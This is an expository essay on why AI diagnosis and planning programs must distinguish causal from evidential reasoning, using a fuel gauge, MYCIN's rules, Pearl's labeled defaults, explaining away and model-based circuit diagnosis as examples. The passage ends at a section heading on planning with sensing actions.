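# Why artificial agents must separate causes from evidence: the arguments from diagnosis and planning

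## Observing, intervening and finding out: the basic distinctions

Causal reasoning means predicting what follows from a cause, or from an action that brings the cause about. Evidential reasoning means inferring what is probably true from observations, often inferring a cause from its effect. A mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects the exhaust is reasoning from evidence. The same mechanic reasons causally when predicting that a new bracket will stop the rattle. Programs that diagnose faults or plan actions have to do both, and since the 1970s researchers in artificial intelligence have argued over whether, and how, such programs must separate the two.

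A car's fuel gauge illustrates much of that argument. A driver who sees that the gauge reads empty can fill the tank, push the needle up by hand, or check the tank with a dipstick. Filling the tank adds the fuel the driver needs, while pushing the needle changes only the reading. Using the dipstick changes neither the fuel level nor the reading, only what the driver knows.

In the vocabulary of diagnosis, a fault is the condition that produces the trouble and whose removal ends it, a symptom is an observable effect of a fault, and diagnosis is the inference from symptoms to fault. If the trouble is a car about to stop on the motorway, the fault is the empty tank and the reading is its symptom. (If the tank is full and the trouble is only that the driver keeps pulling into filling stations for nothing, the fault is in the gauge.)

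### What the driver can infer from the reading

In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) used a tank and a gauge to explain how their program predicts the effects of repairs on devices such as printers, cars and gas turbines. Their gauge can be working, stuck on empty, stuck on not-empty, or backwards. The version here leaves out the backwards gauge and uses invented numbers. The tank is empty with probability 0.2. Whatever the tank holds, the gauge works with probability 0.90, is stuck on empty with probability 0.05 and is stuck on not-empty with probability 0.05.

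When the tank is empty, the gauge then reads empty 95% of the time, because it either works or happens to be stuck on empty. It also reads empty 5% of the time when the tank has fuel. Multiplying these rates by the probabilities for the tank gives the probabilities of the four combinations of tank state and gauge reading.

| | Gauge reads empty | Gauge reads not-empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank empty | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
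| Fuel in tank | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Seeing the needle on empty rules out the right-hand column. The remaining probability is 0.23, of which 0.04 belongs to cars with fuel, so P(fuel | reads empty) = 0.04/0.23 = 0.174. If the needle had read not-empty, the same calculation would have given P(fuel | reads not-empty) = 0.76/0.77 = 0.987.

This step is called conditioning. It means revising probabilities after learning that a variable has a certain value, written P(y | x), and it changes our view of the world without changing the world itself. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in the chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, describe it as narrowing one's focus to the cases in which the variable has that value.

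Suppose an artificial agent in the driver's seat wants fuel in the tank and scores each action by looking up the probability of fuel in the state the action leads to. Pushing the needle makes the gauge read not-empty, and the table gives a 0.987 probability of fuel when the gauge reads not-empty. Filling the tank scores 1, but it costs money and requires a detour. Unless the agent gives great weight to the 0.013 difference, it pushes the needle and drives off with the same 0.174 chance of fuel as before.

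The figure of 0.987 is correct for cars whose needle stands at not-empty because the tank and the gauge put it there. Among 1,000 drivers whose gauges read empty, about 174 have fuel. If all 1,000 push their needles to not-empty, every gauge reads not-empty, but still only about 174 drivers have fuel. The agent's mistake was to apply 0.987 to cars whose needles had been pushed.

### Why an intervention cuts arrows

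An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a value from outside the model. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, add that the action must not work by manipulating other variables in the model. If the model of a lamp includes the switch, flipping the switch is an intervention on the switch, while unscrewing the bulb is an intervention on the light. Filling the tank is an intervention on the tank and not on the gauge, even though the needle will also move unless it is stuck.

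The notation do(x) means setting a variable X to the value x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y after X has been set to x. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain the difference between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) using populations. P(y | x) is the distribution of y among the individuals who happen to have the value x, while P(y | do(x)) is the distribution y would have if everyone had X fixed at x.

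A causal model describes a system, from causes to effects, and predicts the results of interventions. For the car, it needs three variables.

```
Before the push:   tank  →  reading  ←  condition of the gauge

After the push:    tank     reading = not-empty     condition of the gauge
```

Each arrow stands for a direct influence. The two arrows into the reading together represent one mechanism, the float and wiring that normally position the needle. Holding the needle at not-empty with a finger overrides that mechanism. The needle's position then no longer depends on the amount of fuel or the condition of the gauge, so it is no longer evidence about the tank. Erasing the two arrows represents this loss of dependence. The rest of the drawing stays the same because nobody has touched the tank.

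People seem to distinguish observing from intervening without effort. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Causal Reasoning*, a person who sees that the lights are on infers that someone is home, but does not infer this after switching the lights on themselves.

The same operation works on equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill in which the knob determines the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If someone then forces the flame to low by outside means, we can predict the result by replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leaving the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare and the knob stays on high, because setting a variable changes its effects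 but not its causes.

With probabilities, the rule is to write the whole distribution as a product with one factor per variable, then delete the factor for the variable that the agent sets. The car's distribution is P(tank) × P(gauge condition) × P(reading | tank, gauge condition). Pushing the needle sets the reading, which removes the last factor and leaves P(tank) × P(gauge condition). The probability of fuel under this distribution is 0.8.

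That is 0.8 and not 0.174, which can look like an error. It is the right answer for a driver who pushes the needle without having looked at it. The driver in the example looked first, and the order matters. Poole and Mackworth reserve the expression P(x | do(z), y) for doing z and then observing y. When the observation comes first, the intervention may undo the very thing observed (the needle cannot read both empty and not-empty), so their account of counterfactual reasoning uses separate variables for the situation before and after, and goes through three steps:

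1. Work out what the observation implies about its causes. The empty reading lowers the probability of fuel from 0.8 to 0.174. It also raises the probability that the gauge is stuck on empty, from 0.05 to 0.05/0.23, or 0.217.
2. Make the change: set the new reading to not-empty and cut the arrows into it.
3. Query the altered model, using the probabilities from step 1. The tank is not an effect of the reading, so the probability of fuel is still 0.174.

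All of the movement happened in step 1, when the driver looked.

### A case where the mistake is tempting

Most textbook examples of confusing evidence with causes involve obvious mistakes, such as a driver pushing a gauge's needle to change what it measures. *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (2023) uses smoking and tooth color, which are correlated, though whitening a smoker's teeth does nothing to the habit. Treating a patient is also a kind of repair, and medicine supplies harder cases, so the problem may not be confined to agents without common sense.

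Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through figures for 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. Among men, 93% of those who took it recovered, against 87% of those who did not. Among women, the rates were 73% and 69%. The drug looks helpful for both. But only 87 of the 350 people who took the drug were men, against 270 of the 350 who did not, and men recovered more often with or without it. Across both sexes, about 78% of those who took the drug recovered, against about 83% of those who did not. A program that chose treatments by comparing P(recovery | drug) with P(recovery | no drug) would therefore withhold it.

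The causal graph has arrows from gender to drug-taking, from gender to recovery and from the drug to recovery. Giving the drug to everyone cuts the arrow from gender to drug-taking. P(recovery | do(drug)) is therefore the average of the recovery rates for men and women who took the drug, weighted by the shares of men and women in the whole population rather than among those who chose to take it. The probability of recovery is 0.832 with the drug and 0.782 without it, so the drug raises recovery by about five percentage points, although the raw comparison showed a lower recovery rate among those who took it.

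This calculation assumes that gender is the only thing that influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. It also assumes that the arrow runs from gender to the drug, which is hardly in doubt. But the same counts could have come from a study that split patients by high and low blood pressure, measured at the end and affected by the drug. Then no arrow would enter the drug variable, so there would be none to cut. The pooled comparison would be correct, and the same percentages would count against the drug. Because the table of counts is identical in both cases, whoever analyses it has to know from some other source which way the arrow goes.

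### Why the arrows can point either way

The graphs so far have been causal by definition. Most programs that diagnose with probabilities use a more general kind of graph, the Bayesian network, whose arrows need not be causal.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and arrows, without cycles, that encodes a joint probability distribution. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents, and each variable comes with a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

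P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

These networks are economical because their graphs leave out arrows between variables that do not directly influence each other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop them, gives the example of a garden in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014). The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, rain and the sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. There is no arrow from season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables. The table for slipperiness therefore needs to include only wetness as an influence.

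A network can store the same probabilities with any ordering of the variables. Someone could start with slipperiness and end with the season, although the graph might need more arrows. Gutmann (2025) explains in lectures at Edinburgh that the arrows in an ordinary network follow the ordering the modeler chose, and that they are assumed to represent a causal direction only in a causal graph.

There are two ways to draw the tank and its reading when we leave out the condition of the gauge.

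| | Tank → reading | Reading → tank |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for the first variable | P(fuel) = 0.8 | P(reads not-empty) = 0.77 |
| Stored for the second variable | P(reads not-empty \| fuel) = 0.95; P(reads not-empty \| no fuel) = 0.05 | P(fuel \| reads not-empty) = 0.987; P(fuel \| reads empty) = 0.174 |
| Probability of fuel and a not-empty reading | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.77 × 0.987 = 0.76 |
| Fuel after do(reads not-empty), without having looked | 0.8 | 0.987 |

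The other three combinations match as well, so the two networks give the same answer to every question about what to believe after an observation. Their predictions differ when someone pushes the needle. In the left-hand network, the push cuts the arrow from tank to reading, and the tank is unaffected. In the right-hand network, no arrow enters the reading, so the push leaves the arrow from reading to tank in place, and the model predicts that pushing the needle will very probably put fuel in the tank.

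The right-hand network is an evidential model, which describes a system from effects to causes. The driver can read the diagnosis directly from its table, without calculating anything. An agent that only ever had to answer "is there fuel?" could use this model without making a mistake, but the model fails when the agent starts choosing actions.

The same thing also happens in plain logic, without probability. An earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook has an example of a light that is on exactly when two switches are both up or both down. One can write this as a rule for the light in terms of the switches, or as a logically equivalent rule for the first switch in terms of the light and the second switch. But if both switches are up and somebody puts the first one down, the light goes out and the second switch stays where it was. The formula alone would also allow the second switch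 to go down and the light to stay on.

How far data can settle the direction of an arrow depends on the rest of the graph. Poole and Mackworth are right in general that knowing a probability distribution is not enough to determine the consequences of actions. Pearl's survey gives a more exact result, proved by Verma and Pearl in 1990. Two graphs can represent exactly the same distributions if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two variables that are not directly connected point to a third. A chain A → B → C therefore fits the same data as the fork A ← B → C. With only the tank and the reading, there is no third variable for arrows to meet at, so the arrow between them can be reversed and the graph will still fit the same data.

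When the condition of the gauge is included, however, two arrows meet at the reading, one from the tank and one from the gauge. Tank and gauge are independent of each other, but become dependent once the reading is known. Someone who recorded all three in thousands of cars could find that pattern and work out that the arrows point into the reading. One could still draw a network with arrows coming out of the reading, but only by adding an arrow between the tank and the gauge, as though one affected the other. The inference requires assuming that the independence is not a numerical coincidence and that no hidden common cause is at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers further cases in which data suffice, such as when the order of events in time is known. So observations can sometimes yield causal knowledge, but only with the help of an assumption that did not come from them.

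### Changing a fact and learning it

The dipstick introduces a separate distinction between world-changing actions, which alter the state of the world, and sensing actions, which alter only what the agent knows. Heckerman and colleagues make much the same distinction for their troubleshooting programs, whose plans consist of observations and repairs, either of which can cost something.

Suppose the dipstick is completely reliable. With probability 0.174 it comes up wet, and the driver's probability for fuel rises to 1. With probability 0.826 it comes up dry, and the probability drops to 0. The average over the two outcomes is 0.174 × 1 + 0.826 × 0 = 0.174, the driver's original probability. For any sensing action, the agent's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, average out to its current probability. So a driver can expect to know more after looking, but cannot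 expect looking to make fuel more likely. Filling the tank, by contrast, raises the probability from 0.174 to 1 whatever the tank held before.

| Action | Tank | Reading | Probability of fuel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank | Changes | Follows the tank, if the gauge works | 1 |
| Push the needle | Same | Changes | 0.174 |
| Use the dipstick | Same | Same | 1 or 0, averaging 0.174 |

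Pushing the needle on a fuel gauge changes the world, but it changes the reading, not the amount of fuel in the tank. An agent could therefore perfectly separate actions that change the world from those that only provide information, and still push the needle because it believes the reading determines the fuel level. An agent with a flawless causal model of the car could still make a mistake about the dipstick if it cannot represent its own ignorance.

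The dipstick is useful because its result affects what the driver does next. If it comes up wet, the driver can skip the filling station and also learns that the gauge must be stuck on empty, since nothing else in the model would explain the gauge's reading. If it comes up dry, the driver fills the tank, and the probability that the gauge is stuck on empty falls from 0.217 to 0.01/0.19, or 0.053.

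Most real actions both change the world and reveal something about it. Starting the engine is a test, but it also burns fuel. Filling the tank until the pump cuts out shows roughly how much fuel was missing, but it also destroys evidence, because nobody can then dip the tank to check whether the gauge was right. An action that only senses is an idealization, though usually a harmless one when the action is using a dipstick.

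### The two arguments

According to the argument from repair, an agent that repairs things needs to know what causes what, and knowing which symptoms go with which faults is not a substitute, however accurate that knowledge is. An agent can make an unwelcome reading go away in many ways, only some of which would remove the fault. It cannot use the correlation between fault and symptom to tell which ones would, because the correlation is the same whichever of the two is the cause. It needs to know how each change would affect the fault.

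The argument from planning is that a planner must distinguish between changing a fact and learning it. The argument concerns agents that do not know everything relevant about their situation, and so need some actions to find things out and others to get things done. Both kinds of action can end in the same belief. A driver whose dipstick came up wet believes that there is fuel in the tank, and so does a driver who has just filled up. If a planning program records only that final belief, it will treat dipping the tank as an easy way to obtain fuel.

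Pearl (1987), an early and compact statement of the common ground, distinguishes between rules that lead from a cause to an expected effect and rules that lead from an effect to a likely explanation. Much of diagnosis relies on the explanatory rules. But Pearl argued that planning depends on predicting what one's actions will achieve, so a program needs the cause-to-effect rules, even where the beliefs they produce have less support than direct evidence would give them.

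Both claims can be challenged on the word "needs". A driver who had pushed a hundred needles and recorded whether each tank had fuel could learn to stop without ever drawing a causal arrow. An agent could also condition on a fuller description of what happened. If it asks how probable fuel is given that the needle read empty and that it then pushed the needle itself, ordinary conditioning returns 0.174 without cutting any arrows, provided its probabilities cover its own pushes correctly. Whether this always works is one of the points in dispute between evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the action that would be the best news, and causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the action with the best expected effects. The planning argument is open to a similar challenge, because a planner that averages over the possible dipstick readings before taking one already finds that dipping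 leaves the chance of fuel at 0.174. It may not need a label marking the dipstick as a sensing action, as long as it makes that prediction correctly.

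## Diagnostic rules that ran from symptom to fault, 1976–1990

MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and blood infections. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built it in the 1970s and stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, about 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter condensed from Shortliffe's 1976 book, includes several of them. Under one rule, an organism that is rod-shaped, aerobic and gram-negative (the result of a staining test) probably belongs to the enterobacteria. The rule has a weight of 0.8, which the designers called a certainty factor. The type of bacterium determines how it takes up the stain, so this rule runs from effect to cause.

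A MYCIN consultation started from the goal of finding out whether any organism needed treatment. The program looked for a relevant rule and found that organisms associated with significant disease need treatment. It then had to establish whether this organism was significant, which was likely if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could infer where a sample came from, so the program asked the physician. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls this backward chaining, in contrast to forward chaining from data to conclusions. Both terms describe the order in which a program tries its rules, which is easy to confuse with the direction of causation. Once the physician had answered, the program still inferred the infection from the evidence.

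The designers knew of another approach from DENDRAL, an earlier program for identifying chemical structures, which proposed candidate structures and tested them against the data. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains why MYCIN could not do the same. It had no good way to narrow down the possible organisms and combinations of organisms in advance, and no single piece of data could guide its search as the mass spectrum guided DENDRAL's. MYCIN therefore collected evidence for each hypothesis and made only the inferences that its rules stated, without working out what else the hypothesis would lead one to expect.

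Running rules only from symptoms to infections prevented a kind of mistake. If the program had also had rules from infections to symptoms, it could have reasoned from one infection to an expected fever, and from that fever to a different infection that also causes fever, although nobody had taken the patient's temperature. Jerry Wallis later wrote a program that reasoned in both directions. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a further difficulty he met, which was that the search for an answer could spread through every rule connected to the question. His remedy was to multiply the weights along a path and abandon the path if the product fell below 0.2. For example, the program drops a path with weights of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, because their product is 0.196. This cutoff limits the search, but it would not prevent the fever mistake if the weights were high.

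Because of this restriction, MYCIN could not predict. For example, one of its treatment rules recommends clindamycin, with a weight of 0.99, if the organism is bacteroides, but the rule does not represent what clindamycin does to bacteroides. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an analysis of MYCIN, argues that rules from data to hypotheses are condensed from underlying models of disease, and that only those models can justify them. The program lacked the models that the physicians had used to supply its rules. Wallis and Shortliffe experimented with adding causal information to the rules, mainly so that a program could explain its reasoning better.

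A few of MYCIN's rules did run from cause to effect. One suggested treating a patient with burns for *Pseudomonas*, a dangerous bacterium that often infects burned skin. The burns are evidence of the infection only because they help cause it. MYCIN did not record which rules ran in which direction, and it combined their weights by the same formula: two positive weights x and y become x + y(1 − x), so 0.8 and 0.4 make 0.88.

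MYCIN's advice seems to have suffered little from its rough handling of evidence. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the weights to increasingly coarse scales. When only 0, 0.5 and 1 were left, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the recommended therapy changed in only three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests this is because one drug often covers many organisms. Diagnostic errors matter more with most machines, since replacing the starter, for example, does not fix a dead battery.

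### Joe's age

In the 1980s, researchers trying to formalize common sense often used default rules, which normally hold but allow exceptions. In his 1987 paper *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, Pearl argued that default rules lead to wrong conclusions unless a program distinguishes between rules that go from causes to effects and rules that go from effects to causes.

Suppose a program has a default rule that a child who can read and write is over seven, and another rule that a child who can recite Shakespeare can read. If it learns that a boy called Joe can recite Shakespeare, it should conclude that he is over seven.

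Suppose instead it learns that Joe's father is a professor of English, and it has a rule that a child with such a father can read. To make the rule more plausible, Pearl adds that Joe is known to be over six. It can reasonably conclude from the father's job that Joe can read, but not that he is over seven. If anything, the job weakens the case that he is over seven, because it is another explanation for any reading he can do.

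The two cases have the same logical form, in which a new fact leads to "Joe can read", which leads to "Joe is over seven". Pearl objected to repairing the rule about age with an exception for professors' children, because many other circumstances help a child to read early and the rule would need an exception for each of them. He also objected that the exception would apply when it should not. If someone tests Joe and finds that he reads like a ten-year-old, he is probably over seven, even if his father is a professor.

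Pearl concluded that the program has to keep track of how it came to believe that Joe can read. Another of his examples shows that keeping track of the belief's strength is not enough. An observer sees that one man cannot stand up and infers that he is injured. The observer also sees that another man, Harry, is injured and infers that he will be unable to stand. The observer now believes the same two things about both men, but would more readily suspect the first of being drunk. This holds even if the first man had only slight difficulty standing and the observer is sure that Harry cannot stand at all.

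### Labels for rules and beliefs

Pearl's solution was to label every default rule as causal (fire, so smoke) or evidential (smoke, so fire). A belief is E-believed if it is a fact given to the program or the conclusion of an evidential rule. It is C-believed if the program reached it only through causal rules, so that it rests on expectation alone. Pearl allows inferences from three of the four pairings of rule type with belief type.

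| | Premise is E-believed | Premise is C-believed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | Conclusion becomes C-believed | Conclusion becomes C-believed |
| Evidential rule | Conclusion becomes E-believed | No conclusion |

Pearl's test case is a lawn. Rain and the sprinkler each make the grass wet, and wet grass makes shoes wet and feels cold. Each of these links has a causal rule in one direction and an evidential rule in the other. Without labels, a program that learns that the sprinkler was on can infer that the grass is wet, and from the wet grass that it rained. With labels, the inference goes as follows:

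1. "The sprinkler was on" is a given fact, so it is E-believed.
2. The causal rule from sprinkler to wet grass applies, and "the grass is wet" becomes C-believed.
3. The causal rule from wet grass to wet shoes applies, and "my shoes are wet" becomes C-believed.
4. The evidential rule from wet grass to rain does not apply, because its premise is only C-believed.
5. The evidential rule from wet shoes back to wet grass does not apply either, so the program cannot go round in a circle and turn its own prediction into evidence.

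If the program had instead learned that the grass feels cold, "the grass is wet" would be E-believed, and the evidential rules would suggest both rain and the sprinkler as explanations. The same distinction applies to Joe. His father's job makes it C-believed that he can read, so the evidential rule about age does not apply.

The three steps are not enough when a program receives both the fact that the sprinkler was on and a direct observation that the grass is wet. "The grass is wet" is then E-believed as well as C-believed, so the program applies the rule that infers rain from wet grass, even though the sprinkler already explains the wetness. To prevent this, Pearl proposed that the program also store the reasons for each belief and block the rule in such cases.

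Actions raise a related difficulty. Suppose a gardener empties a bucket over the lawn and the program records only that the grass is wet. Any fact it is given is E-believed, so the program infers that it rained. To avoid this, it would need a causal rule for buckets that overrides the direct observation of wet grass. The previous section's method of cutting the arrows into a variable when somebody sets it works however the gardener wets the grass, as long as the program also records that someone wet it.

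### What causal rules add

Pearl gave two reasons to keep causal rules, even though C-believed conclusions are the weaker kind and MYCIN's designers mostly did without such rules.

One is planning, which relies on predictions. Someone choosing between a book and a video game for Joe's birthday would want to know whether he can read. His father's profession is a poor guide to his age but a useful guide to what he will do with a book. (Giving the book does not change whether Joe can read, so the example concerns the circumstances of an action. The same rules would also predict an action's effects, such as the wet grass that follows from turning on the sprinkler.)

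Pearl's other reason concerns diagnosis itself. The evidential rule "if a car will not start, its battery is probably dead" has many exceptions, including a burned-out starter, missing spark plugs and an empty tank. People do not seem to store a list of these exceptions with every possible explanation, yet they stop suspecting the battery when they learn that the starter has burned out.

But only some reasons to expect the car to fail should have this effect. Pearl compares the burned-out starter with his wife's report that the car won't start. Both give him strong reason to believe that the car won't start and that he will be late for his meeting. Yet the starter should block the conclusion that the battery is dead, while the report should support it, because the starter is a cause of the failure and the report is an effect of it. A program with labeled rules could therefore determine which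 beliefs should suppress rival explanations without a list of exceptions.

Pearl did not claim that labels alone could do this reliably. If every causal rule suppressed rival explanations, the profession of Joe's father would block the inference from reciting Shakespeare to being over seven, an inference Pearl wanted to keep. Missing spark plugs are enough to explain why a car will not start, but old ones are a weak explanation, so the battery could still be at fault. A program therefore needs some measure of how strongly a cause predicts its effect. Pearl (1988), in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning*, the journal version, suggests that roughly grading rules by strength would provide most of the benefit.

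### Explaining away with probabilities

A Bayesian network supplies the missing degrees of belief. Suppose a car's battery is dead with probability 0.10 and its starter is burned out with probability 0.02, independently (the numbers here are invented). Either fault stops the car from starting. A car with neither fault still fails to start 5% of the time if its spark plugs are new, and 20% of the time if they are old. If the car fails to start, a witness who has tried it reports that it won't start with probability 0.95. If the car does start, the witness still reports that it won't with probability 0.01.

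For a car with new plugs, the probability of at least one of the two main faults is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.118. The probability that it won't start is 0.118 + 0.05 × 0.882 = 0.162. A dead battery always stops the car, so P(battery dead | won't start) = 0.10/0.162 = 0.617. The table gives similar calculations, with new plugs in every row except the last.

| What the driver knows | Probability that the car won't start | Probability that the battery is dead |
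|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| The starter has burned out | 1 | 0.100 |
| The witness reports that the car won't start | 0.948 | 0.585 |
| The driver has tried the car and it won't start | 1 | 0.617 |
| It won't start, and the starter has burned out | 1 | 0.100 |
| It won't start, and the plugs are old | 1 | 0.340 |

The burned-out starter and the witness both lead the driver to expect that the car won't start, but only the witness raises the probability of a dead battery. If the driver has tried the car and then finds that the starter has burned out, the probability of a dead battery drops from 0.617 back to 0.100. This effect is called "explaining away". A car with a burned-out starter will fail whether or not its battery is dead, so the failure is no longer evidence about the battery. Finding old plugs instead would lower the probability only part of the way back to 0.100.

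Pearl had published a method for such calculations in 1986. According to Kinney's *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning*, the paper began with the question of how people revise their beliefs with so little effort. Each proposition in the network has two measures of support, one from its causes and one from its effects. The burned-out starter gives "the car won't start" a great deal of causal support but no evidential support, so nothing passes from that proposition to the battery. The two measures serve the same purpose as the C and E labels, but they can vary in degree.

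*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), first presented at a workshop in 1986, showed that fixed weights like MYCIN's cannot give consistent results when a single piece of evidence bears on two hypotheses, unless no other rule bears on either hypothesis. The paper uses a story by Kim and Pearl in which a neighbor phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes remembers that an earthquake once set it off, and on the way home he hears a radio report of an earthquake. The alarm should raise his suspicion of burglary much more before the report than after it. A MYCIN-style rule from alarm to burglary cannot reflect this change, because its weight stays the same whatever else the program knows.

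Rules from symptom to fault can also run into trouble when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose someone draws balls from one of three equally likely urns, putting each ball back. One urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, one holds only white balls and one holds only black. If the first ball is black, the probability of the mixed urn stays at one third. If a white ball has already come out, a black ball proves that the urn is the mixed one. A rule from "black ball" to "mixed urn" would therefore need a weight of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. MYCIN mainly had to determine which of many organisms a patient had, so it regularly chose among more than two possibilities.

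In the network for Mr. Holmes, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, whose table gives the probability of ringing for each of the four combinations of these causes. The table doubles in size with each additional cause that can be present or absent, but the network is easy to extend. If Holmes remembers that it is April 1 and that he played a prank on his neighbor last year, he can add an arrow from April Fools' Day to the phone call, and only the table for the phone call has to change.

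Explaining away does not by itself require causal arrows, and Heckerman and Horvitz say that theirs may stand for mere association. As with the fuel gauge, a network with its arrows reversed would give the same diagnoses but would need an extra arrow, here between battery and starter. Drawing the arrows from causes to effects is practical because it keeps the tables small and local.

### Diagnosis from a model of the device

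In the table above, a burned-out starter leaves a 10% chance that the battery is also dead. A program that stops at the first good explanation will miss such double faults. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program called the General Diagnostic Engine, which starts from a description of how a device is put together and what each component does when it works, rather than from rules or probability tables linking symptoms to faults. It predicts how the whole device should behave and looks for discrepancies with what the device actually does.

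A circuit with three components, X, Y and Z, is enough to show the method. X doubles its input and passes the result to Y, which adds 1, and to Z, which adds 2.

```
                       ┌──→  Y: adds 1  ──→  expected 7, observed 9
3  ──→  X: doubles  ───┤
                       └──→  Z: adds 2  ──→  expected 8, observed 8
```

If X and Y both worked, Y's output would be 7. It is 9, so at least one of them is broken. Z's output looks normal, but we can still infer from it that if Z works, its input must be 6. Y has the same input, so if Y also works, its output must be 7. Since it is 9, at least one of Y and Z must be broken.

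Each of these pairs is a conflict, meaning a set of components that cannot all be working given the observations. In the same year, Raymond Reiter published a general theory of such diagnosis that showed how to get from conflicts to faults. A recent restatement, *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022), describes a minimal diagnosis as a smallest set that "hits" every minimal conflict, meaning that it contains at least one component from each and would miss a conflict if any component were removed. The circuit has two minimal diagnoses. Either Y is broken, or X and Z are both broken, with X putting out 8 and Z adding nothing. Measuring the wire that leaves X would distinguish them, since a reading of 6 points to Y and a reading of 8 to X and Z. The General Diagnostic Engine also proposes measurements of this kind.

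To treat a component as faulty, the program drops its equation and keeps the others, so nobody had to foresee a reading of 9 and write a rule for it, or list the ways in which X can break. An intervention changes a set of equations in much the same way, as in the gas grill example. This method of diagnosis suits devices that people have designed, because somebody has the plans, but MYCIN's designers had no comparable plan of a patient.

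A model of how a device works is still not quite a causal model. The argument that Y or Z must be broken ran backwards, from Z's output to its input. An equation such as "output = input + 2" can be used in either direction to check whether a set of equations is consistent with the observations. The direction matters when someone intervenes. If an engineer forces Z's output to 10 from outside, X's output stays the same, even though the equation read backwards would make it 8.

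### Two rule sets for one light

The same point applies to logical rules that contain no numbers. Poole and Mackworth write two sets of rules for the light from the previous section, which is on exactly when two switches are both up or both down.

```
Causal model:       light on  if  switch 1 up and switch 2 up
                    light on  if  switch 1 down and switch 2 down

Evidential model:   switch 1 up  if  light on and switch 2 up
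                    switch 1 up  if  light off and switch 2 down
```

In each model, the statement on the left is false unless one of its rules makes it true, and the designer takes the other two statements as given. The causal model derives the light from the switches, and the evidential model derives switch 1 from the light and switch 2. Both allow the same four states, in which either exactly one or all three of the statements "light on", "switch 1 up" and "switch 2 up" are true, so no observation can distinguish them. Either model can be used to work out the position of switch 1 from the light and switch 2.

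Suppose both switches are up and the light is on. To predict what a change will do, we set the changed statement to its new value, ignore any rules for it, keep the other given statements as they were, and derive the rest.

| Change | Causal model predicts | Evidential model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts switch 1 down | Light goes off, switch 2 stays up | Light stays on, switch 2 stays up |
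| Someone puts switch 2 down | Light goes off, switch 1 stays up | Light stays on, switch 1 goes down |
| Someone removes the bulb | Light goes off, both switches stay up | Light goes off, switch 1 goes down |

The evidential model is logically equivalent to the causal one, but all its predictions are wrong. The middle row is like an example in Pearl's *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* (2002), in which a program is asked what happens if we open the left of two locks and answers that the right lock might close. This answer satisfies the program's initial logical constraint, which does not require the untouched lock to stay as it was.

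An agent that both diagnoses and acts has to reason from effects to causes and from causes to effects. The lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 5.9* (Poole and Mackworth, 2010) describe two ways to do this. A designer can write rules in both directions and use one reasoning mechanism for all of them, as Pearl did with his labels. Or the designer can write only rules from causes to effects, and the agent can diagnose by looking for assumptions that would imply the observations, which is called abduction. The second design has no rule from wet grass to rain that could fire at the wrong moment.

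### Causal rules in later logic

The second arrangement now has its own logic. Bochman, in *Default Logic as a Species of Causal Reasoning* (2023), uses rules of the form A ⇒ B, meaning that A causes B. He keeps most of the principles of ordinary logic but drops the one by which every statement implies itself. Every accepted statement must have a cause among the other accepted statements. To keep the chain of causes from going back forever, a modeler can let chosen statements count as their own causes, so explanation ends with them.

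Pearl's lawn example needs a few such rules. Rain causes wet grass, the sprinkler causes wet grass, and the absence of both causes dry grass. Rain and the sprinkler need no further cause, whether present or absent. If the grass is wet, three situations are possible: rain alone, the sprinkler alone, or both. If the sprinkler was on, two remain, one with rain and one without, so no conclusion about rain can be drawn. The system gets this right without evidential rules or labels on beliefs. It cannot determine which of the remaining situations is more likely, and a program would still need probabilities to do that.

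Bochman shows that both the equations in Pearl's causal models and the default rules that Pearl had criticized in 1987 translate into rules of this kind. The translation defines a default precisely, as an assumption that one must accept unless there is a cause for the opposite. The presumption that a circuit component works fits this definition naturally. In *Causal reasoning from almost first principles* (2024), Bochman derives a theory covering both the equations and the defaults from a single principle about when it is rational to accept a proposition.

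Such a logic does not determine which way the rules should point. Bochman discusses the ideal gas law, PV = kT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a fixed amount of gas without specifying which is the effect. Heating the gas raises its pressure if the chamber is rigid, and its volume if a piston can move freely. A program would need information about what the apparatus holds fixed, and what somebody is doing to it, before it could produce a causal rule.

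## Planning with actions that only give knowledge, 1985–2014

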